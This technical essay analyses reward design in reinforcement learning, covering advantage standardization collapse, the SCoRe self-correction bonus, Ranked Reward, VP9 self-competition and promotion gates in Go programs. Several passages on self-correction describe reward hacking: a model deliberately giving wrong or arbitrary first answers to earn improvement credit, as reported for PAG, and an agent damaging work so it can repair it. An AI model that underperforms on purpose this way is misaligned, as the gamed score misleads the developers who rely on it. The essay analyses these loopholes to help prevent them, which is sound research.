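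### Why a smaller coefficient didn't help

A reward worth at most 0.1 shouldn't be able to compete with one worth 10. The trouble comes from groups in which every attempt fails, which are common on hard tasks. Let $C$ be the task reward that all the attempts share and $s_i$ the total change in prediction score on attempt $i$, so that $R_i = C + \lambda s_i$. Standardization removes added constants and common multipliers, so $C$ and $\lambda$ both drop out:

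$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda(s_i-\bar s)}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

where $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $s_i$. The small weight on brevity in Li and colleagues' experiments lost its effect in the same way. With any noticeable prediction reward, a group of failures therefore contributes a full-sized push toward predictability instead of nothing. This makes success rarer, which makes groups of failures more common. In the two runs where Wang tracked their share directly, it rose to 100 percent and stayed there.

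Wang tested the cancellation by training with $\lambda$ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Advantages in failed groups reached about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend as $\lambda$ increased. Final success rates were 1, 0 and 1 percent. The advantages could get this large because the trainer pooled all the steps from four attempts, up to 200 samples, before standardizing. With only four samples, no advantage can exceed 1.5.

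The derivation leaves out a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. If differences in that penalty dominated a group, $\lambda$ would have no effect either, so the sweep alone can't show which of the two small terms caused the collapse. The baseline runs had the same penalty and never collapsed, which is better evidence that the penalty wasn't the cause.

### What prevented the collapse

The table shows success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The middle column averages the last six checks during training, and the last column comes from a larger test of the final model.

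| Training setup | Late in training | 140-game test |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction reward, standardized | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward, standardized | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, mean subtracted only | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, mean subtracted only | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward, standardized, all-failure groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, trained with PPO | 37.5% | – |

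Removing only the division by the standard deviation prevented the collapse. The prediction reward then did no harm, but the agent did about as well without that reward. Dropping groups of failures also prevented the collapse, but it discarded 23 to 77 percent of the samples at each step, and the agent ended with lower performance.

Reducing $\lambda$ to zero early in training avoided the collapse, but a slower reduction didn't. When Wang removed the division after an agent had collapsed, its success rate stayed at zero for another 50 steps, because an agent that never succeeds has no task reward to learn from.

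PPO, which has no group statistics to divide by, did not collapse, and its prediction accuracy peaked at 60 percent. But Wang did not run PPO without the prediction reward, so the result doesn't show whether the reward harmed PPO. Two other methods also avoided collapse, one that subtracts a group mean without dividing and one that standardizes across the whole batch. A method with finer groups that still divided by each group's spread collapsed. This suggests that the main danger is dividing by the spread within small groups, though Wang had only one run per setup.

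Two further runs help distinguish the effects of noise from those of exploitation. When Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers that varied as much, success fell to 23 percent but never got stuck at zero, presumably because the agent could not control the numbers. Another agent, rewarded for *progress* in prediction accuracy, also avoided collapse, but it scored 32 percent on the 140-game test, compared with an average of 44 percent for three baseline runs. With so few games, the difference could be chance.

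The study used one model family, one agent framework, one design for the prediction signal and a quarter of the usual training budget. All-failure groups also can't fully explain the collapse, because the same reward caused one in WebShop, where partial scores keep strict all-failure groups from forming. Wang's broader explanation is that a small reward becomes dangerous whenever it supplies most of the variation within a group.

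### Paying for a better second attempt

In self-correction training, a model answers a question, gets a prompt to look for mistakes, and answers again. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6 percent of the math problems tested on the first attempt but only 41.4 percent on the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts, but the model mostly learned to stop changing its answers.

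Their method, SCoRe, adds a bonus for improvement. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Leaving out KL penalties, the total reward is

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2-r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2 .$$

The coefficient on the first answer is negative whenever $\alpha$ is greater than 1. SCoRe uses $\alpha = 10$, so the coefficient is −9. A wrong answer followed by a right one then earns 11, compared with 2 for two right answers. If the trainer credited the first attempt with this total, a model that could already solve the problem would earn more by getting it wrong first.

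SCoRe avoids this because it credits each attempt only with its own immediate reward, a detail given in the paper's appendix. The tokens of the first attempt therefore receive $r_1$ and no share of the bonus. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ between attempts, the first attempt would instead receive $r_1 + \gamma[r_2 + \alpha(r_2-r_1)]$. The coefficient on $r_1$ would then be $1-\gamma\alpha$, which is negative when $\gamma\alpha > 1$. Kumar and colleagues did try $\gamma = 0.8$, but with $\alpha = 1$, which leaves the coefficient at +0.2, so that run didn't test the loophole. The model again ended up not correcting its answers.

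Crediting attempts separately also changes the bonus's effect. By the time the model writes its second answer, $r_1$ is fixed, so $-\alpha r_1$ is just a baseline. After a right first answer, the second attempt earns 1 if right and −10 if wrong. After a wrong first answer, it earns 11 if right and 0 if wrong. The difference is 11 in both cases, so on average the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11. This gives the second attempt more weight relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty, but it doesn't favor improving an answer over repeating a correct one.

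Training has two stages. The first is meant to get the model used to changing its answers. Only the second attempt earns reward, and a strong KL penalty (for math, ten times the ordinary one) keeps the first attempt close to the original model's. In the second stage, both attempts earn reward and the strong penalty is removed, so the first attempt's quality depends mainly on its own reward.

| Test and model | First attempt | Second attempt |
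|---|---|---|
| Math, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Math, SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| Math, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Coding, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% |
| Coding, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% |

On math, the change in accuracy from the first attempt to the second went from −11.2 to +4.4 points. Most of this 15.6-point improvement came from a drop in the share of problems that went from right to wrong, from 15.8 to 1.4 percent. The share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 percent. The bonus itself added 1.8 points to second-attempt accuracy, or nine problems out of 500, and left first-attempt accuracy unchanged.

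On coding, the gap in accuracy between the first and second attempts grew from 3.0 to 12.2 points. Second-attempt accuracy rose by 7.9 points, and first-attempt accuracy fell by 1.3. Because a model can widen the gap by doing worse on its first attempt, second-attempt accuracy is a safer measure of success.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, reimplemented SCoRe with $\alpha = 10$ on two newer models. Average first-answer accuracy across nine benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 55.3 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 32.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B. They describe the rewards as "per turn, with no discounting across turns", so it is unclear whether the bonus also counted toward the first attempt's reward. If it did, the rise would be surprising, because first-attempt correctness would have had a coefficient of −9. On Gemma, other training methods raised first-answer accuracy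 to about 37 percent. SCoRe may have fallen short of this because it spends half its training keeping the first attempt from changing.

Self-correction training also didn't teach Qwen3-8B when to keep an answer. When the model had to respond to its own argument against its first answer, it abandoned a correct answer on 12 percent of questions after SCoRe and on 10 percent before any training.

### When a worse start pays

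Suppose the first attempt has quality $b$ and the final one has quality $f$. The first attempt earns $wb$ directly, and the trainer also credits it with a fraction $\kappa$ of the later reward:

$$wb + \kappa\,[\,f + \alpha(f-b)\,].$$

If $f$ stays the same, lowering $b$ increases this credit only when $\kappa\alpha > w$, which never happens with $\kappa = 0$, as in SCoRe. The actions that set the baseline must be credited with the later improvement, and that credit must outweigh the direct reward for starting well. In practice a worse start often leads to a worse finish, which further weakens the incentive to lower the baseline. If SCoRe passed full credit back to the first attempt, deliberately doing worse on that attempt would increase its credit only if each point of accuracy lost there lowered second-attempt accuracy by less than about 0.82 points.

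*PAG* (2025) reports that a model did learn to start badly. The model answers a question, judges whether its answer is right, and revises any answer it judges wrong. In one test, the researchers removed the reward for the first answer but credited that answer with the reward for the judgment that followed. The model began giving arbitrary first answers, which were easy to identify as wrong, and then correcting them. Final accuracy still rose normally, so a developer who watched only final answers would have missed the problem.

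Abbasloo and Cheng report the same kind of exploit in their codebase. Their method has the model answer, argue against its answer, rule on the argument and answer again. The first answer shares credit with everything the answering side does afterwards, so $\kappa$ is 1, but a correct first answer also earns a full reward of its own. If the first answer, ruling and final answer are all right, the total is $1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4$. The reward for a right final answer doubles when both the first answer and the counterargument's answer are wrong, which gives $0 + 0.4 + 2 = 2.4$. If the counterargument is right, recovering from a wrong first answer earns only 1.4. A wrong first answer can therefore earn as much in total as a correct one, but never more. First-answer accuracy rose on both models, but it also rose under the other training methods, so Abbasloo and Cheng treat this as a safety check and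 not as evidence that the method works.

Potential-based shaping handles the problem by rewarding the first step too. If the trainer gives a reward of $\alpha b$ for getting from a fixed starting point to the first attempt, then lowering $b$ reduces that reward by as much as it increases the later one. *WorkRover* (2026), which trains agents on long office-style tasks, uses frozen checks to score the work before and after each turn. Earlier turns can share in a gain if their results contributed to it, but a loss is assigned entirely to the turn that caused it. If an agent damages the work in one turn so that it can repair it in a later one, the damaging turn receives the whole loss and can receive at most part of the gain.

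A trainer can also choose not to reward improvement. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets a model try a question several times and gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer on any attempt. The model still practices recovering from mistakes, but the reward for a correct answer is no larger when it follows a wrong one.

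## Bin packing and video compression: beating one's own recent score

A game program that plays against itself always has an opponent of about its own strength. If the opponent were much weaker or much stronger, the program would win or lose whatever move it made, so it couldn't learn which moves are better. A program that packs boxes or compresses videos has no opponent, but its trainer can create something similar by rewarding it when it beats its own recent scores.

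### Ranked Reward

Laterre, Cohen and colleagues (2018), in *Ranked Reward*, tried this on bin packing. Their program had to fit blocks into a single box with the smallest possible surface area or, in two dimensions, rectangles into a larger rectangle with the smallest possible perimeter. A neural network suggested moves and predicted the final reward, and a tree search explored possible continuations before each move.

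The raw score is an absolute standard. In three dimensions, it is the surface area of an ideal cube with the same total volume as the items, divided by the surface area of the box the program used. In two dimensions, it is the perimeter of an ideal square with the same total area as the items, divided by the perimeter of the box. A perfect packing scores 1.

The trainer keeps the 250 most recent raw scores in a buffer. The program attempts 50 new problems per round, so the buffer covers five rounds. The trainer then sets a threshold $r_\alpha$ at a chosen percentile of the buffer, such as the 75th, and replaces each raw score $r$ with a ranked reward $z$:

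$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } r > r_\alpha \text{ or } r = 1 \\ -1 & \text{if } r < r_\alpha \\ \pm 1 \text{ at random} & \text{if } r = r_\alpha < 1 \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose the items have a total area of 100. The ideal container is a 10 × 10 square, whose width and height add up to 20. If the program packs the items into a 10 × 12 rectangle, the sum is 22 and the raw score is 20/22, or about 0.91. The table shows how the reward for this packing and two better ones changes as the threshold rises.

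| Stage of training | Threshold | 10 × 12 (0.91) | 10 × 11 (0.95) | 10 × 10 (1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.87 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Middle | 0.95 | −1 | Coin flip | +1 |
| Late | 1.00 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The 10 × 12 packing earns +1 early in training and −1 later, although it is exactly as good as before.

If ties earned +1, the program could get the full reward forever by repeating its current score. The coin flip makes a tie worth zero on average, so beating the threshold is always worth more.

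The rule also makes an absolute exception for perfect scores, which earn +1 whatever the threshold. Once more than a quarter of the scores in the buffer are perfect, the 75th percentile is 1 and can't rise further. The reward is then a fixed test that only perfect packings pass. If the program packs every problem perfectly, every reward is +1, and the rewards give no reason to change the policy. Without the exception, these packings would tie with the threshold and earn +1 or −1 at random. They would still earn more on average than imperfect ones (0 against −1), but the randomness would add noise to training when the program had nothing left to learn.

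The exception helps only if a perfect score is attainable. Laterre and colleagues made their problems by cutting up a square or cube, so every problem had a perfect solution. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias and recommend testing the method on problems whose best solution is unknown.

### When nobody knows the best possible score

Morpion Solitaire is a pencil-and-paper game in which the player adds dots to a grid to complete lines of five. The score is the number of moves made before getting stuck. *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Preuss and colleagues, 2020) applied Ranked Reward to the game. At the time, the record was 82 moves, and mathematicians had proved only that no game could last longer than 121. Because no perfect score was known, the researchers dropped the rule's exception for perfect scores.

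Their program reached 67 moves, one fewer than the best human score. They warn that a small buffer easily fills with scores near 67, after which training gets stuck. Most games then tie with the threshold and earn random rewards. The rewards would look the same if 67 really were the maximum, so a developer can't tell from them whether to stop or keep searching.

Beloborodov, Ulanov and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Quantum-inspired Algorithm for Combinatorial Optimization*, examined this trap on Max-Cut, the task of splitting a network's nodes into two sets so that the links between the sets have the largest possible total weight. They trained an agent to adjust a setting of an existing optimization algorithm while it ran, with the threshold at the 99th percentile. On one network, the best known total was 11,620, but many easily found solutions reached 11,617. An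 agent stuck at 11,617 earns +1 about half the time by coin flip, so the +1 for an occasional better solution hardly stands out.

A method called Rescaled Ranked Reward replaced the coin flip. Solutions above the threshold receive a reward of 0.99, and those below it receive −0.01. All ties receive the same reward, chosen so that recent rewards average zero. If 90 percent of recent solutions tie and the rest fall below the threshold, a tie receives about 0.001.

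Beloborodov and colleagues emphasize that this makes better solutions easier to distinguish. The new values also make experimenting worthwhile at much lower odds of success. Suppose a change of strategy turns a tie into a better solution with probability $p$ and into a worse one otherwise. The change raises the expected reward only if $p$ is above 50 percent under the original rule, but the threshold falls to about 1.1 percent under the rescaled rule.

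The researchers tested both rules on ten networks. After 500 training steps from scratch, agents matched the best known total on 73 percent of the networks with the rescaled rule and 53 percent with the original. When the agents had first practiced on random networks, the figures were 80 and 70 percent. Even the best agents fell short of the best known total on two of the ten networks, reaching 1,999 instead of 2,000 on one of them.

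### The percentile as a difficulty setting

The program wins by beating the threshold, which it does about half the time at the 50th percentile, a quarter of the time at the 75th and a tenth of the time at the 90th. Laterre and colleagues compare raising the percentile to choosing a stronger opponent. Because the threshold rises and falls with the program's scores, the win rate stays roughly constant whether or not the program is improving.

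During training on problems with ten items, the program learned faster with any of the three percentiles than with raw scores, and fastest with the 75th. Laterre and colleagues suggest that raw scores make it hard to tell a perfect packing from the next best one, because their scores differ by only about 0.04. A threshold between those scores gives the perfect packing +1 and the other −1. They think the 50th percentile was slower because it also rewards many mediocre packings, and the 90th because it rewards too few packings early on.

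Faster training did not always lead to better test results. The table shows average raw scores on test problems, where the trained network chose its moves without the tree search.

| Training reward | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no ranking | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
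| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In three dimensions, ranking helped at every percentile. In two dimensions, ranking at the 75th percentile trained fastest but did worse than no ranking on problems with 10, 20 or 30 items. Ranking at the 90th percentile beat no ranking only with 10 items. The paper's conclusion that Ranked Reward outperforms training on raw scores is too broad for the two-dimensional networks.

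The 50th percentile was the most reliable choice. It came first or tied for first in every case except the ten-item problems in three dimensions, where it trailed by 0.001. The test problems came from squares and cubes 30 units wide, while the training problems came from ones 10 units wide, so the results partly reflect how well each policy generalized to larger sizes.

A trainer can also avoid choosing a percentile by using the rank itself as the reward. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) did this in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* for a simple two-player board game in which they wanted the program to win quickly. The reward for each game was the fraction of recent games with a worse outcome. The program learned to play well without anyone specifying how much a quick win was worth. When play is close to perfect, however, almost all games end the same way, so ranks carry little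 information. Schmidt and colleagues rely on random moves during training to keep the outcomes varied.

### Problems of unequal difficulty

Ranked Reward compares scores from different problems, which causes trouble when some problems are harder than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.87, the best possible packing of one problem scores 0.80, and even a careless packing of another scores 0.90. The program then always gets −1 on the first problem and +1 on the second. On both problems, good and bad packings get the same reward, and the +1 can reinforce careless moves.

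Laterre and colleagues recognized this source of noise and tried having the program attempt the same problem several times and compare the attempts, as GRPO does with its groups of answers. This made no difference in their experiment because their problems were about equally hard. A simple packing heuristic got similar scores on most of them.

### Video compression under a bitrate limit

Videos vary much more in difficulty. A video of a person talking in front of a still background takes far fewer bits to encode than a sports highlight of the same length. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to handle this variation. They started from MuZero, a DeepMind program that had learned board games and Atari games using a neural network and tree search.

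VP9 is a video format that YouTube uses widely. For each frame, the agent picks a number from 0 to 255 that sets how heavily to compress it. It aims to maximize the video's overall quality while keeping the bitrate, the average number of bits per second, below a target. If the agent uses too many bits on early frames, it has to compress later ones more heavily.

A common way to enforce such limits is to subtract a weighted penalty from the reward when the agent exceeds the target, but the right weight depends on the video and the target. When Mandhane and colleagues tried a penalty whose weight adjusted during training, the agent needed 256 percent more bits than VP9's standard encoder for the same quality. It came within 5 percent of the target bitrate less than 1 percent of the time.

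They replaced the penalty with what they call self-competition. For every combination of training video and target bitrate, the trainer keeps a running average of the agent's past quality and past overshoot (the amount by which it exceeded the target). It checks the bitrate first:

- If the new encoding or the past average exceeds the target, only overshoot counts. The agent earns +1 for a smaller overshoot than its average and −1 for a larger one.
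- If both are within the target, only quality counts. The agent earns +1 for better quality than its average and −1 for worse.

Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second and the agent has been exceeding it by 20 on average. A new encoding that exceeds it by 10 earns +1, regardless of its quality. Once the average no longer exceeds the target, the same encoding earns −1.

This removes the need to estimate how hard each video is, because the agent competes only with its own record on that video. It also removes the need to decide how heavily to penalize overshooting the target. The target is still an absolute standard, and using fewer bits than it allows earns no extra reward. The agent also doesn't gain by encoding a video badly to make its next attempt look better, because each encoding is credited only with its own result.

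The "average" is mostly the agent's latest attempt. In the published pseudocode, the newest encoding gets a weight of 0.9 and all earlier encodings share the remaining 0.1. It also gives a reward of +1 for a tie, while the paper's formula gives 0. If the researchers used the pseudocode's rule, an agent could earn reward by repeating itself exactly, which Ranked Reward's coin flip was designed to prevent.

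Mandhane and colleagues tested the agent on 3,062 five-second clips, with the trained network choosing the compression settings without tree search. The table shows savings relative to VP9's standard encoder at equal quality, according to three measures. The agent trained on PSNR, which measures pixel errors. The other two, SSIM and VMAF, are meant to reflect how viewers perceive quality.

| | Standard encoder | Self-competition | Augmented version |
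|---|---|---|---|
| Bits saved at equal PSNR | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |
| Bits saved at equal SSIM | – | 3.68% | 5.11% |
| Bits saved at equal VMAF | – | 0.53% | 1.88% |
| Encodings over the target | 64.0% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| Encodings over by more than 5% | 6.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Encodings within 5% of the target | 71.3% | 84.1% | 70.1% |

The paper's headline figure, a 6.28 percent reduction in size at equal quality, comes from the augmented version. This version compares PSNR minus 0.005 times the overshoot, rather than PSNR alone. Overshoot is negative when an encoding is under the target, so the agent can win by saving bits when it can't improve quality. The 0.005 is roughly the average exchange rate between bits and quality in the training videos. The best version therefore reintroduced a fixed trade-off, though small changes to the value made little difference.

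The savings were smaller on the measures the agent hadn't trained on, especially VMAF. This suggests part of the gain was specific to PSNR, although all three measures improved.

DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reported an average bitrate reduction of 4 percent after the system launched on part of YouTube's live traffic. Google DeepMind (2023) repeated that figure and said it had extended the work to deciding how to group frames and which ones to use as references for others.

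These results don't isolate the benefit of rewarding a policy for beating its own past performance, since the only alternative reward in the paper was a penalty that was hard to tune. Kemmerling and colleagues suggest that part of the benefit may come from keeping rewards between −1 and 1, because the best settings for tree search depend on the range of rewards. They doubt this fully explains the success of Ranked Reward, which beat raw scores that already lay between 0 and 1, but they consider the question open for simpler comparisons with past performance.

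Keeping a separate record for each of 20,000 training videos at five target bitrates also means maintaining 100,000 averages, and the agent has to encode each video several times at each bitrate before the average is a useful comparison. Mandhane and colleagues suggest that a neural network could learn to predict the averages instead, including for videos the agent has never encoded.

### Competing with a past policy

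Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, stored a past version of the policy instead of its scores, for two reasons. A past policy can attempt the same problem as the current policy, so the comparison adjusts to the problem's difficulty. With a single threshold for all problems, even the best possible solution to a hard problem can earn −1. A past policy also provides a comparison at every step, whereas a stored score gives the agent little information about where it did better or worse.

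They tested the method on two planning problems. In the traveling salesman problem, the agent looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In job-shop scheduling, it assigns the steps of many jobs to machines to finish all the jobs as early as possible.

During training, the learner plays a game against the past policy. Both start with identical copies of a problem and take turns adding to their own solutions, without affecting each other's. The past policy always makes its most probable move, while the learner uses tree search. A neural network takes both unfinished solutions as input and predicts which will turn out better. A tie counts as a win for whichever side moves first, which is chosen at random, so matching the past policy earns the learner zero on average.

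Pirnay and colleagues show that subtracting the past policy's expected score from the learner's doesn't change which moves are best, because the past score acts as a baseline. But in training they kept only the sign of the final difference, because late improvements are small and their size is hard to predict. Using only the sign turns the past policy's result into a threshold, and that can change which moves are best.

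The table shows how far the solutions fell short of the best known ones. The second method runs the past policy on the same problem but gives the learner only that policy's final score.

| Learner competes with | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 20 jobs, 20 machines | 30 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw score) | 0.6% | 6.4% | 27.2% | 29.0% | 27.5% | 34.4% |
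| Past policy's final score | 0.8% | 5.7% | 44.4% | 17.8% | 191.9% | 222.1% |
| Past policy, step by step | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 18.4% | 21.3% | 30.6% |

Competing step by step worked best on every problem size except the smallest scheduling problems, where the two forms of competition were about equal. It used half as much tree search as the other methods. On the largest problems, competing against a final score was worse than not competing at all. Since both forms of competition adjust to the difficulty of each problem, the results suggest that the step-by-step information matters a great deal.

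A difference in opponents somewhat complicates the comparison. In the step-by-step method, the learner played against its current policy instead of the stored one in a fifth of games, which helps when the learner starts out too weak to learn from the stored policy. The published algorithm for the final-score method doesn't include such games, and that method failed to improve early in training on the 100-city problems.

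Keeping only the sign of the difference creates another risk. If a new policy shortens nine routes by 1 kilometer each and lengthens a tenth by 20, it wins nine games out of ten, but its routes are 11 kilometers longer in total. Pirnay and colleagues warn that an agent can get better at beating itself while its true performance declines. For the traveling salesman problem, they therefore replaced the stored policy only when the new one produced a shorter total distance on a fixed set of 300 problems.

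## Go programs promoted for beating the previous version

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A program's strength can be measured only by its games against opponents, whereas a delivery route can be scored by its length and a packed box by its surface area. Developers whose programs learn without human examples have often used an earlier version as the opponent, and some let a new version take over only after it had beaten the old one.

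### AlphaGo Zero's gate, and what came after it

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from the rules alone, by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it combines a neural network with a tree search, as the bin-packing program later did. The search usually finds a stronger move than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner of each game and to suggest the moves the search chose. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

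Every 1,000 training steps, Silver and colleagues saved a checkpoint and had it play 400 games against the best network so far. If it won more than 55 percent of them, it became the new best network, which generated the self-play games used for training and served as the opponent for later candidates. They set the threshold above 50 percent "to avoid selecting on noise alone". If a checkpoint failed, training continued and produced another candidate 1,000 steps later.

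The gate only determines which network generates the self-play games used for training. The reward comes from those games, where the program wins or loses against a copy of itself.

DeepMind soon dropped the gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, in which the latest network plays all the training games, whether or not it can beat its predecessor. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, so a program can reach superhuman strength without a gate. The match doesn't show that the gate was useless, because AlphaZero also trained on twice as many positions and differed in several other ways.

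KataGo, an open-source program, brought the gate back in a weaker form. A candidate had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current network (Wu, 2020, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). The table shows how often a candidate would pass each test, given its true chance of winning a single game and assuming the games are independent.

| True win rate against the current network | Passes AlphaGo Zero's gate | Passes KataGo's gate |
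|---|---|---|
| 45% | Almost never | 9% |
| 48% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | 99.8% |

AlphaGo Zero's promotion test rejects nearly every network that isn't stronger than the previous version, but it also rejects most that are only slightly stronger. KataGo's test mainly rejects networks that have become clearly weaker.

### A fixed rule and a moving opponent

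Self-play works unusually well in Go because the opponent changes while the rules for deciding who won stay fixed. There is therefore no reward model whose errors the program could exploit, and winning is the real goal, not a proxy. The changing opponent keeps the games close enough to learn from, and Ranked Reward imitated this effect with a moving threshold.

A program's results against its own copies can't show how it would do against other opponents, but because the rules of Go are fixed, developers can also test it against anyone. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 by 100 games to 0.

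### How small wins inflate a rating

Developers usually track progress with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, its predicted win rate $p$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A win rate of 55 percent corresponds to a lead of $400\log_{10}(0.55/0.45) \approx 35$ Elo points. If a developer requires a 55 percent win rate for promotion and rates each network only by its match against the previous one, every promotion adds at least 35 points. Ten promotions at that minimum add about 350 points, so the last network would be expected to beat the first in 88 percent of games.

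The true figure can be much lower, partly because a candidate can pass the gate by luck. A candidate exactly as strong as the current network passes AlphaGo Zero's gate about once in fifty tries. When it does, the rating rises by at least 35 points although the program is no stronger. Unlucky results don't offset these gains, because a candidate that fails the gate never enters the chain of ratings.

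Adding up the rating gains from each promotion can give the wrong total even when every match result is accurate. Elo ratings assume that differences in strength add up, and *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games Are Transitive, Not Additive* argues that this need not be true of real games. Suppose each network beats every earlier network in exactly 55 percent of games. The newest network is always the strongest, but after ten promotions it still beats the first one only 55 percent of the time, rather than the 88 percent implied by adding the gains. An improvement may also work only against the previous version, for example by exploiting a habit that other players don't have. In the extreme case, strategies beat each other in a circle, a problem that leagues of past players are meant to address.

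Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals when they calculated its ratings, because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

Without a gate, promotion no longer favors lucky networks, but the measured ratings are still noisy. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, had no gate and rated each new network by its games against the last. In *Self Elo*, Borrmann (2018) simulated 100 such networks with 450 test games each, assuming that 40 percent of games were draws and that each network was truly 1 rating point stronger than the one before. Under these assumptions, a single match has a standard error of about 13 points. These errors add up to a standard error of about 127 points after 100 networks, when the true gain is only 100. About a fifth of the time, a steadily improving program would be rated lower than when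 it started.

Another participant proposed comparing every new network with a fixed reference network of known strength, and replacing the reference only when the gap became too large. The error would then grow only when the reference changed, instead of with every new network.

### Leela Zero against an opponent that stayed the same

Leela Zero was a volunteer project that reproduced AlphaGo Zero's method, including the 55 percent gate. Its rating scale set random play at zero. By the summer of 2018 its rating was near 12,000, while AlphaGo Zero's highest published rating was 5,185. In the Go forum post *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, chut asked how to interpret the difference.

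Another forum member, Uberdude, answered with matches against ELF, a Go network from Facebook. The ELF network in these matches never changed, so any change in the results came from Leela Zero or chance.

| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's own rating | ELF's win rate | ELF's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 468 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 375 |
| 29 July | 11,806 | 72.5% | 168 |
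| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 236 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 146 |

From 4 May to 30 July, Leela Zero's self-play rating rose by 1,114 points, but ELF's lead over it shrank by only 232. Uberdude concluded that the self-play rating was growing about five times too fast. The August result gives nearly the same ratio. A participant in Borrmann's discussion estimated the inflation at about threefold but didn't show a calculation.

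Between the two July rows, the project's self-play rating rose by 38 points while its results against ELF got worse. The project had just switched to a larger type of network. Some of the drop against ELF could be chance.

Luck in the promotion matches could explain nearly all of the inflation. Leela Zero had roughly 29 promotions from 4 May to 30 July, and each added an average of about 39 points to its rating but only about 8 points of measured strength against ELF. A candidate that is 8 points stronger than the current version wins 51 percent of its games on average and has about a 7 percent chance of scoring at least 55 percent in a 400-game match. When it does, its score corresponds to an average lead of about 42 points, close to the 39 that Leela Zero recorded.

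Another forum member, Bill Spight, suggested instead that Leela Zero's networks might have improved in ways that mattered against each other while keeping weaknesses that ELF could exploit. Matches against one outside opponent can't separate this explanation from luck. Wu notes that Leela Zero trained partly on games played by ELF networks, so ELF wasn't an entirely independent opponent either.

### Stopping after forty cycles without a promotion

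With a gate, a natural rule for ending training is to stop when new candidates no longer pass. The developers of Leela Zero Score, a variant of Leela Zero for a 9 × 9 board, decided in advance to end training after 40 cycles without a promotion.

Leela Zero Score's promotion matches gave its last network a rating near 4,720. A rough calibration against networks from another program, SAI, put it near 2,950. The developers used this figure to choose opponents for a further 207 matches of 20 games each. Those matches placed the network about 1,500 points below the best SAI network, on a scale that reached about 5,500, which implies a rating nearer 4,000. The promotion matches therefore overstated the network's strength by about 700 to 1,800 points, depending on the calibration.

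The stopping rule correctly indicated that progress had ended. The developers had enlarged the network after 900,000 self-play games, and the outside matches confirmed that the next 400,000 games brought no real improvement. But training had settled on a much weaker player than SAI. Developers can't detect this from a lack of promotions, which shows only that new versions have stopped beating the previous one.

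The 1,500-point rating gap probably came from training Leela Zero Score on the score difference, not from the promotion matches. Leela Zero Score learned to predict the difference in points at the end of the game, whereas SAI used the same training pipeline but learned from wins and losses. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, so a strong player often gives up points to make a win safer. A strong amateur who studied Leela Zero Score's games found that it couldn't do this.

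The stopping rule's reliability depends on the gate. Suppose each cycle tests one candidate in a 400-game match under AlphaGo Zero's rule. If every candidate truly wins 52 percent of its games, the chance of 40 failures in a row is about 1 percent, so the rule would rarely stop a program that is improving by that much. At 51 percent, the chance rises to about 13 percent. A program that has stopped improving has a better than even chance of at least one lucky promotion within 40 cycles, which would restart the count. The rule would be useless with KataGo's gate, because a candidate no better than its predecessor passes more than half the time.

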